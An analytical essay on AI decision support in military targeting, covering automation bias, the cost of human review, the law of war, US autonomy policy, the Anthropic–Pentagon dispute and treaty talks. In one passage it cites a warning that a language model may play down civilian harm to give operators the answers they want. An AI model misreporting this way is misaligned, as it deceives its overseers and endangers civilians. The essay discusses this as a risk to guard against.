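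Goldfarb and Lindsay argue persuasively that AI makes human judgment more valuable, but armies may not supply more of it. If software produces a hundred times as many target nominations and the number of officers stays the same, each nomination gets a hundredth of the attention. Armies could hire and educate more people, as Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend, or they could run targeting with far fewer, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in its exercises.

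A second doubt is whether judgment has to stay human at all. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say in *Prediction Machines* that only humans provide judgment because only humans can express how much they value different results. Lindsay was less certain in 2022 and asked when people would automate judgment, or whether parts of it "cannot be automated". A program could study a general's last 5,000 decisions and predict the next one, which would turn the general's judgment into another prediction problem. Current language models can also produce long arguments about proportionate harm. But a program that copies the general's past choices will copy the bad ones, and those choices contain no information about a change the government made to its war aims this morning. Someone with authority still has to decide whether the program should follow them. The case for human judgment then rests more on who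 has the right to set the goals, and who answers for them, than on what machines cannot do.

Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that systems trained on the past will miss what has never happened before. In 1962, American spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had put no offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done such a thing. This is a good example of the error, but humans made that error, so it gives no reason to prefer human forecasters. Brenner's better argument is that governments react to one another's moves, while the weather does not react to what people do. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. Human forecasters face that difficulty too, though a person may notice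 sooner that the enemy has changed its approach.

### The judgment already inside the analysis

Both divisions depend on analysis being mostly free of value judgments, and critics deny that it is. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, disputes Goldfarb and Lindsay, calling it contentious to suggest that machine prediction efficiently supplies the information needed to pursue a given goal. Downey writes about Israel's targeting software in Gaza and is most concerned with the thresholds at which a system treats something as a threat. Downey argues that where people did intervene in setting these thresholds, they seem to have widened the definition of a target rather than questioned it. Meyer (2024) makes the general point in the subtitle of *Doing AI*, which calls algorithmic decision support "a human activity".

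People write the list of categories, as well as setting the thresholds and the scoring rule behind the ranking. If the list contains "barracks", "warehouse" and "dwelling" but not "shelter for displaced people", the software cannot report the most important possibility about the school. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that decision support systems may also undermine careful weighing through framing effects, which are changes in people's choices caused by how options are presented. "Barracks, 80 per cent" and "one chance in five that this is something else" express the same estimate, but an officer may well react to them differently.

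Goldfarb and Lindsay can partly answer the critics. They already accept that each prediction needs a person to decide what the outcomes are worth, and they treat who decides, and when, as the open question. On that reading, the critics have shown that labellers, engineers and whoever wrote the scoring rule are making those judgments. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that as judgment spreads through an organisation, "everyone is responsible, and no one is." Leaving the judgment to these people is acceptable if they had the authority to make the choice and foresaw the case in which it would apply. A civilian contractor who sets a threshold to get a good benchmark score is not thinking about that authority or about the cases that might arise.

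Defenders of the software can also reply that human staffs have always chosen categories and rankings. An intelligence sergeant who files the school under "probable barracks" has made the same value-laden choice that is built into the detector. This is true, and analysis was never free of value judgments, but there are two practical differences. The commander can ring the sergeant and ask what else the building might be. Sergeants also vary, so one sergeant's careless standard spoils only a few reports, whereas a badly chosen threshold in the software skews every report in the theatre in the same direction.

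The objection therefore undermines the rule that machines may do as much analysis as designers like, though it doesn't show that they must do none. A count of vehicles outside the school contains few value judgments, a label contains more, and a place on a ranked list contains many. How far to trust each one depends on whether someone accountable for the war has examined the choices behind it.

### The triage trap

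Talbert (2026), an American officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, made a sharper version of this objection in January 2026. *The Triage Trap* argues that AI can take away a commander's choice before the commander starts to decide. When the software displays one "best" target and filters out the rest, the only task left is to approve it. Talbert distinguishes this trap, in which the alternatives never appear, from automation bias, in which the officer can see them but gives them too little weight.

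Suppose intelligence officers know that an enemy company is sleeping somewhere in a town. The software gives a school a score of 0.81 and a warehouse 0.78. A commander who saw both scores would realise that at most one building is the company's barracks and would probably order another look. If the screen shows only the school, the commander has a strong candidate and no reason to wait. Everything on the screen is correct, and telling the commander to be more sceptical of the score would not reveal the warehouse. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if the decision then takes longer.

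Talbert offers modest evidence, as an illustration rather than proof. In a training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, whose software was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side door with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software moved that camera down its list, below others where it had more confident matches. An analyst later found him by rewinding the recording and recognising his uneven walk. The example shows that the trap can occur without a malfunction, and that a person can escape it if the discarded material still exists and there is time to go back to it.

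A commander who is given only one target can still refuse it, and that choice matters most to the people in the building. But a refusal needs a reason, and the reason to doubt the school was the warehouse. Talbert also concedes that the pressure is older than AI. A staff that brings a general only one plan creates the same pressure, and a general who dislikes the plan can tell the staff to write another.

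The proposed remedy may be weaker than the diagnosis. In the experiment by Rovira and colleagues, people did badly with wrong advice even when the software showed the top three options or ranked all of them. Showing the warehouse in second place might change little if officers have learned that the first entry is usually right. On that evidence, an unranked list would give better protection. But the staff would have to do some of the work they bought the software to do, and an unranked list of 500 candidates would be useless.

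### Practical judgment with systems nobody can inspect

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that someone could check how the machine reached its output if there were time. With many current systems nobody can, because neither users nor developers can trace how a large neural network gets from input to answer. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can use such systems responsibly if they have good character, trained intuition and some knowledge of what the system does. They compare the user to an animal handler, who cannot see inside a dog's head but learns to tell from small signs when it has found something or is tired.

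Wood and Rebera also think people notice things that no designer would list in advance. Soldiers have at times declined to shoot an enemy who was bathing or sitting in the sun. The man was a lawful target, and a recognition program would have identified him correctly, but something about the scene made the soldier hesitate. Wood and Rebera hold that this sensitivity cannot be reduced to rules, because if it could be, engineers would probably have written those rules into the software.

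That inference is weak, because programs learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody had managed to write rules for that either. The remaining objections are that examples are rare and that people disagree about the right answer. Some officers would call sparing the bather mercy, and others would say he may kill one of their own soldiers tomorrow. Engineers can train a program on either view, but they cannot determine from the data which is right.

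Wood and Rebera's most original suggestion is to treat judgment as a resource that is limited each day and that tiredness or emotional strain uses up. They argue that commanders should leave opaque systems switched off by default and look first for predictable software or a capable subordinate. A commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she expects that she would otherwise run out of judgment before the important decisions are over. In their example, a commander is coping with an enemy build-up but foresees that a second front would overwhelm her. She might let software sort the surveillance reports, or let it run the full targeting cycle against incoming missiles and drones only, and keep her attention for everything else.

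This is a more useful guide than a rule about stages because it takes into account what the person will do with the attention saved. Its serious weakness is that the commander has to judge how much judgment she has left, and exhausted people are poor at that. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should know their subordinates and take decisions away from those who are unfit to make them, but in a crisis the superior may have been awake just as long. They also say that someone who has delegated correctly should end the period with almost no judgment left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary, but a commander who plans the day that way will have little left if there is an attack at dusk.

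Intuition about a machine also depends on feedback, which Klein and Kahneman consider necessary for any expert intuition. A dog's handler gets that feedback within minutes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a civilian study in which workers overrode an algorithm's wrong scores, and it attributes their success to long experience and access to the raw data. It contrasts them with the pilots of an Air France flight, who had never trained without the autopilot and had to take over when it disconnected. Officers who see only the software's conclusions are more like the pilots than the workers.

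### The case for giving machines more

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, describes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) how US Navy F/A-18 pilots take off from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep both hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the jet's angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" and monitor closely, but they remain responsible for the aircraft.

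The general argument for deferring to a machine is that if it is faster and more accurate than a person at some task, letting the person overrule it will on the whole produce worse results, which in war means more dead civilians and soldiers. Despite its warnings, *Stop Saying "AI"* cites a general defence by Fritz (2024) of deferring to decision support systems under certain conditions. Advocates of human judgment also allow for some delegation. Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms, and Wood and Rebera let their commander delegate the same task.

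The catapult launch meets conditions that a strike on the school does not. The Navy has launched jets many thousands of times, everyone can see whether each one flew, and nobody disputes that it should. Missile defence comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since radar can measure speed and direction and everyone agrees on the goal of not being hit, but an airliner or a friendly jet can still look like a threat. With the school, the army may not learn for months, or ever, whether the software was right. "More accurate than people" then describes only how the software did on test images. Even if it identified the building perfectly, that would not settle whether to bomb it.

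Under Kahn's argument, defenders of human review have to show that it improves decisions, and they often don't. A reviewer who rarely catches mistakes and often blocks correct nominations makes decisions worse, even if having a reviewer is reassuring.

### When review pays

A simple inequality shows what the two sides would have to establish. Suppose software nominates targets and the force strikes every one unless a reviewer rejects it. Let *p* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful strike, *M* the cost of missing a real target, and *T* the average cost of the delay for each nomination. For each nomination, review prevents on average *p·d* wrongful strikes, but it also loses (1 − *p*)·*f* real targets and always costs *T*. It pays when

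*p·d·W* > (1 − *p*)·*f·M* + *T*.

In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 nominations (2 per cent) are wrong. The reviewer mistakenly rejects 49 (5 per cent) of the 980 correct ones. Delay does on average a fiftieth as much harm per nomination as missing a target, so over 1,000 nominations it does as much harm as missing 20 targets.

| Per 1,000 nominations | Careful reviewer (*d* = 0.9) | Hurried reviewer (*d* = 0.3) |
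|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations caught | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong nominations that survive review | 2 | 14 |
| Real targets rejected | 49 | 49 |
| Review pays if a wrongful strike is worse than | 3.8 missed targets | 11.5 missed targets |

Almost anyone who thinks about a shelter full of families would accept the careful reviewer's figure. Many would also accept the hurried reviewer's, but that would still mean accepting 14 wrongful strikes, each approved by a person.

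If the software improves until only 0.2 per cent of its nominations are wrong, the careful reviewer catches about 1.8 wrong nominations and rejects about 50 right ones. Review is then worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is worse than about 39 missed targets. The value of *d* may also fall, since people check less carefully when mistakes are rare. If it falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to about 117 missed targets. Better software thus weakens the case for checking every nomination, although it also means fewer wrongful strikes.

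An army can estimate *p*, *d* and *f* by thoroughly investigating a random sample of nominations and by slipping known mistakes and known good targets into the reviewers' queue to see which they reject. The estimates will be poor where nobody can find out what was in the building, and they will go out of date when the enemy changes its habits. Researchers have begun measuring how people respond to AI advice, as Kahn and colleagues did with West Point cadets in a hypothetical target-identification task.

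*W* and *M* cannot be measured. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, weighing a military objective against lives means assigning a value to both, which is both an ethical and a military judgment. *T* can be measured only in part. Analysts can count how many launchers drive away during a ten-minute check, but the harm done by a launcher that gets away has to be valued like that of any other missed target. The law may also require a check even when checking does more harm than good on average.

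The most useful choice is to review some targets and not others, but averaging across all targets hides this option. *W* is far higher for a building in a town than for a launcher in open desert, and *T* is enormous when a missile is 83 seconds away. A commander can apply the inequality to each class of target separately and assign reviewers where they do the most good. This matters because *d* depends on how much time a reviewer has. At one minute each, 1,000 nominations take a single reviewer nearly 17 hours, so a reviewer who has to finish in a morning will have the *d* of the hurried reviewer in the table.

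The inequality covers only the targets that reach a reviewer. If the company was sleeping in the warehouse but the software never displayed it, none of the terms includes that mistake. Somebody would have to search through what the software discarded to count it.

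## What law, ethics and official policy leave to people

The law of war places duties on the people who plan and approve each attack. Much of the dispute about military AI is over whether a person can meet those duties by accepting an AI system's output.

### The law of attack

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core rules on attack as binding customary law.

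Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. A building, such as a former school full of troops, is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as the Protocol's example of a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. The Pentagon long disputed this presumption but added a similar one to its Law of War Manual in 2023. Neither text sets a percentage for doubt, so a commander who reads "barracks, 80 per cent" must decide whether enough doubt remains for the presumption to apply.

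The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. They have to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

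Software changes which precautions are practicable. A commander with a fleeting target can lawfully strike without checking old footage for children entering the school if that check would take analysts two days. Skipping the check is much harder to defend if a program can retrieve the footage in two minutes. A decision support system can therefore raise the standard of care. A commander might reply that the staff had 200 other targets that morning, and the treaty has no explicit rule on whether an army that chooses to strike more often can use having less time for each strike as an excuse. The excuse is weak when the target is a barracks that will still be there tomorrow, because the army itself created the shortage of time.

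Courts judge commanders on what they could have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The modern test, from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. By that standard, relying on a program with a good record in the present conditions can be as reasonable as relying on a good intelligence sergeant. An officer who has never asked about the program's record, or who ignores a readily available image that contradicts its output, has a weaker defense.

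### One proportionality decision

Suppose the staff have confirmed that the school houses the 40-man crew of an air-defence battery. A block of flats stands next door. Software estimates from phone signals and drone footage that 12 people are in the flats at night and 4 at midday. Another program models the blast. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Residents present | Chance that each is killed or badly hurt | Expected civilian casualties | Crew in the school |
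|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 12 | 50% | 6 | 40 |
| Small bomb at night | 12 | 25% | 3 | 40 |
| Small bomb at midday | 4 | 25% | 1 | 10 |

If either bomb would wreck the school, the duty to take precautions rules out the large one, without any need to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The two small-bomb plans are harder to compare. The midday strike harms fewer civilians, but the night strike harms fewer per crew member hit (0.075, against 0.1 at midday). A computer can display both measures, but no legal rule determines which matters more.

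The commander must then decide whether three civilian casualties are excessive. Removing the battery's crew is worth a great deal if transport planes have to fly past it tomorrow to supply a surrounded garrison, but almost nothing if the battery has run out of missiles. Software can estimate how many planes the battery would shoot down, but the law gives no formula for weighing aircrew against the people in the flats. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian harm. It left that judgment to the "reasonable military commander". Reasonable commanders also differ, so the law permits a range of answers.

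A program trained on a force's past approvals could help a legal adviser spot a proposal far outside normal practice, but it would not show that normal practice was lawful.

People also need to question the estimates before weighing them. Small children don't carry phones, so a count based on phone signals will tend to miss them. For a building with twelve residents, an average of three casualties can mean that about three people will be hurt, or that there is a one-in-four chance that the building will collapse on all twelve. Many people would find the second case worse, and the treaty does not specify how to treat it.

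Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how a decision support system might help when time is short. In their example, a target is preparing to move, so an analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The program suggests a strike using a munition with a larger blast radius, flags the larger radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the military lawyer then weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape. This division of work is sensible if the estimate is accurate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down civilian harm that would complicate the mission.

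### A strike that could widen the war

Now suppose that officers from a nuclear-armed ally of the enemy are training the crew inside the school. The officers may be lawful targets, but killing them could bring their country into the war. The proportionality rule helps little, because lawyers generally apply it to the harm expected from the attack itself and leave out what another government might do in revenge.

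AI can help establish whether the foreign officers are there, perhaps by recognising their language on intercepted calls. It can also collect past cases in which the ally lost personnel and use them to estimate the chance of retaliation. There will be few such cases, so an honest estimate might range from 2 to 15 per cent. Even if the chance were known to be exactly 5 per cent, people would still have to decide whether keeping the battery out of action for a week is worth that risk of a much larger war.

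A brigade commander has no authority to accept the risk of a wider war on the country's behalf. In the United States, authority over military operations runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the regional commander, who must work within limits on what subordinates may strike. Congress can declare war and withhold money. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 after MacArthur publicly pressed for a wider war against China. MacArthur knew far more than Truman about fighting in Asia, but the decision to risk a larger war still belonged to Truman. Forecasting better than any general would not give a program the authority to make that decision either.

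Different people answer for different parts of a military decision. Officers answer to their superiors and to military courts for obeying orders and the law of war. The President answers to Congress and the voters for the wider war, although the people who would suffer most may live elsewhere and have no vote. Governments have begun to say explicitly that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024.

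A junior officer using decision support may accept a risk for the whole country without noticing it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that systems tuned for tactical results may give too little weight to political consequences and so recommend escalation. If the rule that scores targets doesn't account for foreign advisers, the school will look like any other barracks on the target list, and nothing will prompt the officer to refer the decision to a superior.

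### Blame and moral skill

Military ethicists disagree about whether AI decision support makes soldiers behave better or worse. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues set out both cases in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

The pessimists' first fear is a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a wrongful killing and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in 2007 about robots that choose their own targets. He reasoned that people deserve blame for what they controlled or could have foreseen, but the programmer could not foresee the killing, the commander could not predict what the robot would do, and punishing a robot makes no sense.

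When an officer approves a strike using decision support, there seems to be no gap in responsibility, but the blame may still fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with a minute per target, no access to the images and a superior who wants the list finished could easily end up in that position.

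Criminal law often lets that officer go free. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and someone who believed a false "barracks" label did not know that. Under the Protocol, the state still owes compensation for violations by its forces. An officer misled by a human informer would go free for the same reason, so this part of the gap long predates AI. But AI may increase the number of such cases if armies use it to strike more often. It could also make responsibility easier to trace than when a sergeant acts on a hunch, because software can record who saw what and when. This would require the army to keep the records and let investigators read them.

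Dobos and colleagues also describe a psychological version of the worry, which they call moral buffering. People who can share the blame with a machine may feel less guilt and therefore take less care. Researchers can test this prediction, and it could be wrong, because officers who expect to carry the whole blame for a program's mistakes might check its output more carefully.

The pessimists also fear moral deskilling, an idea they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor argues that moral judgment is a skill people build through practice, by noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the result. If software regularly does part of this work, the skill may fade. Officers would then lack it when the software fails or cannot help, and perhaps also in civilian life after leaving the forces.

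Medicine provides some evidence that skills can fade in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they began using it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Spotting a growth is a visual skill, and nobody has shown that judgment about civilian lives declines in the same way.

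Vallor's argument may also be weaker for targeting, because officers who approve strikes may get too little feedback to learn from practice. Some of them may therefore have less moral skill to lose than the argument assumes. Armies could give these officers more feedback, whether or not they use AI.

The optimists start from how people behave under stress. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were more likely to report having mistreated civilians. Software doesn't get angry or tired, and it may detect a child at the edge of the picture that a frightened gunner misses. Optimists also argue that well-supported troops behave better, and Dobos and colleagues contrast them with the poorly equipped Dutch soldiers who were supposed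 to protect civilians at Srebrenica in 1995.

This argument applies only to some kinds of wrongdoing. Better detection can prevent a killing caused by mistaking a camera for a rifle. It would not stop a soldier who clearly sees that a man is unarmed and shoots him in revenge, or a government that has decided to tolerate high civilian casualties. A faster system would help that government carry out its policy sooner.

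Both sides assume that people take notice of the software. But in a test by Dobos and colleagues with 81 Australian cadets, AI labels neither detectably improved nor detectably worsened decisions to shoot. The effect probably also depends on what the software does. The optimists' case is most convincing for tools that only label what is in view, while the fear of deskilling applies mainly to tools that recommend a strike.

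### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions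 include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack by engaging incoming objects, not people. The policy therefore already allows for cases, such as a missile 83 seconds away, in which there may be no time to approve each shot.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive covers weapons but not decision support, although both can affect who dies. The directive's text mostly supports this reading. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that cues or ranks targets for an operator only if the software is part of a weapon system. The directive therefore covers a program inside a missile battery that ranks incoming aircraft, but apparently not a program in a headquarters that does much the same job by ranking buildings for any available aircraft to bomb.

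Some rules do cover decision support. The law of war applies to every strike. Under the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, personnel are to use appropriate judgment and care with AI in general. But the directive's specific requirements, such as realistic testing against an adapting enemy and interfaces that trained operators readily understand, apply to weapon systems.

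The directive also has a weakness in targeting, because it counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An officer who approves the only building shown on the screen has selected it under that definition, even if the software had already discarded every alternative.

Critics propose different changes to the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend it to decision support, name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, and require careful human review of each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would redefine an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would cover future programs that direct drone swarms on their own, but not a system that waits for an officer's approval, however little the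 officer knows. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal therefore addresses hurried approval more directly.

### The 2026 rewrite and Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, and that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

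According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, President Trump's memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. The memorandum's wording is narrower, because the sentence that holds commanders responsible "at every level of command" refers to duties about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Elsewhere the memorandum requires AI to be controllable and to respect the chain of command, but it does not specify how much an officer must know before approving a target.

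Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a rapid rewrite would cut testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into harming allies or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Gallego also asked what protections would cover targeting recommendations from decision support systems, a question that matters however the Pentagon defines a weapon.

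Both chambers of Congress address the subject in their annual defence bills. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Senate text as more detailed and its path through Congress as uncertain. The House version directs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues but leaves it more discretion.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, less than seven months after the strike on the Minab school, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Critics warn that targeting could move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026). The witnesses and the White House disagree more about what threatens human control than about whether people should decide. The White House memorandum treats slow adoption and dependence on suppliers as the main dangers, while the critics worry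 about the speed of targeting.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon dropped Claude from Maven because of a dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits on a military tool. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the best AI models of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them would endanger troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence, and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could do.

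Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a supplier helping to set limits on the armed forces, which they saw as the role of Congress and the courts. In their view, a company that could withdraw a tool over its own interpretation of a contract might do so in the middle of an operation.

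The Pentagon has the better argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that the software will still work tomorrow. Anthropic's argument about reliability is separate. A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and an aircraft maker does not take over military command by stating a maximum safe speed. But a pilot can still exceed that speed, whereas Anthropic wanted terms that would bind the user.

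The White House memorandum settled the matter in the government's favour. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system their missions depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, observers largely see this as a response to the Anthropic case.

The two sides also lacked a shared definition of what they were arguing about. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) connects the push for military AI to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not "fully autonomous" ones. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions covered a language model that helps an officer draw up a list of targets, so even if the company had won the dispute, an officer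 with one minute per target would have had no more time to check.

### Agreements between states

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, holds that legal duties in an attack fall on people. In its view, AI may inform but must not replace the judgments of those who plan and approve attacks. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, place and duration of use and require human supervision.

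The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals more directly with decision support. It applies to military AI generally, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. They agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no test of whether the training has worked, so a state could report that it had complied after giving its officers only an hour's lecture on automation bias.

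Countries have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that has 128 member states and works by consensus. The latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that more than 100 states wanted new law, arguing that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Russia has long held that existing law is enough, and the United States has preferred voluntary standards.

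Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the Geneva talks and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) calls this consensus minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

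Even a successful treaty might have changed little for decision support, because the talks concern weapons that can act without a person's approval. Some campaigners want a broader scope. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said a treaty should address technologies already on the battlefield, including AI in the targeting cycle.

Nine days after the conference, Britain proposed a different route. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. The proposal covers AI in general, and Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents,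 and independent checks. A targeting cell whose officers approve a thousand nominations in an hour could already claim to be under human control. The compact would affect such a cell only if it specified what officers must be able to see, and how long they must have, before their approval counts as oversight.

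## Laboratory experiments on reliance and time pressure

Most rules and proposals on military AI depend on the person who approves a machine's output noticing errors in that output. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether people do notice such errors. They started with the cockpit because computers already did much of the work of flying airliners.

### The first measurements

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA, brought the term "automation bias" into use in 1996. Two years later, they and their colleagues reported a simulator experiment with experienced airline pilots. A false warning indicated an engine fire, although other instruments contradicted it. Pilots shut down the healthy engine, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

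Every pilot in that study had the automation, so nobody could tell how often they would have made mistakes without it. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to decide which button to press at 100 events, for example when a gauge seemed to enter its red zone. Students with the aid saw messages that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

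On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. The aid therefore caused omission errors that people working alone hardly ever made. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Cummings (2006) overstates this result in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describing the students as almost always following wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, but the average was about two in three, and fewer than a quarter of the students followed all six.

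The aid still helped overall. Students who had it got 88.7 of the 100 events right, against 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong or silent. By these figures, the aid is worth having unless a mistake it causes is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake it prevents. For a gauge, the two mistakes are probably equally bad. If the mistake it causes is calling a shelter a barracks, and the mistake it prevents is overlooking a truck, the ratio could be far higher.

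Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They reported this feeling afterwards, so it may have been an excuse for the mistakes rather than their cause. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of responsibility more directly in 2000 by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance. Cummings reports that these students made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. The benefit came when students had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, so it may not extend to an officer whose superior asks mainly how many targets are finished.

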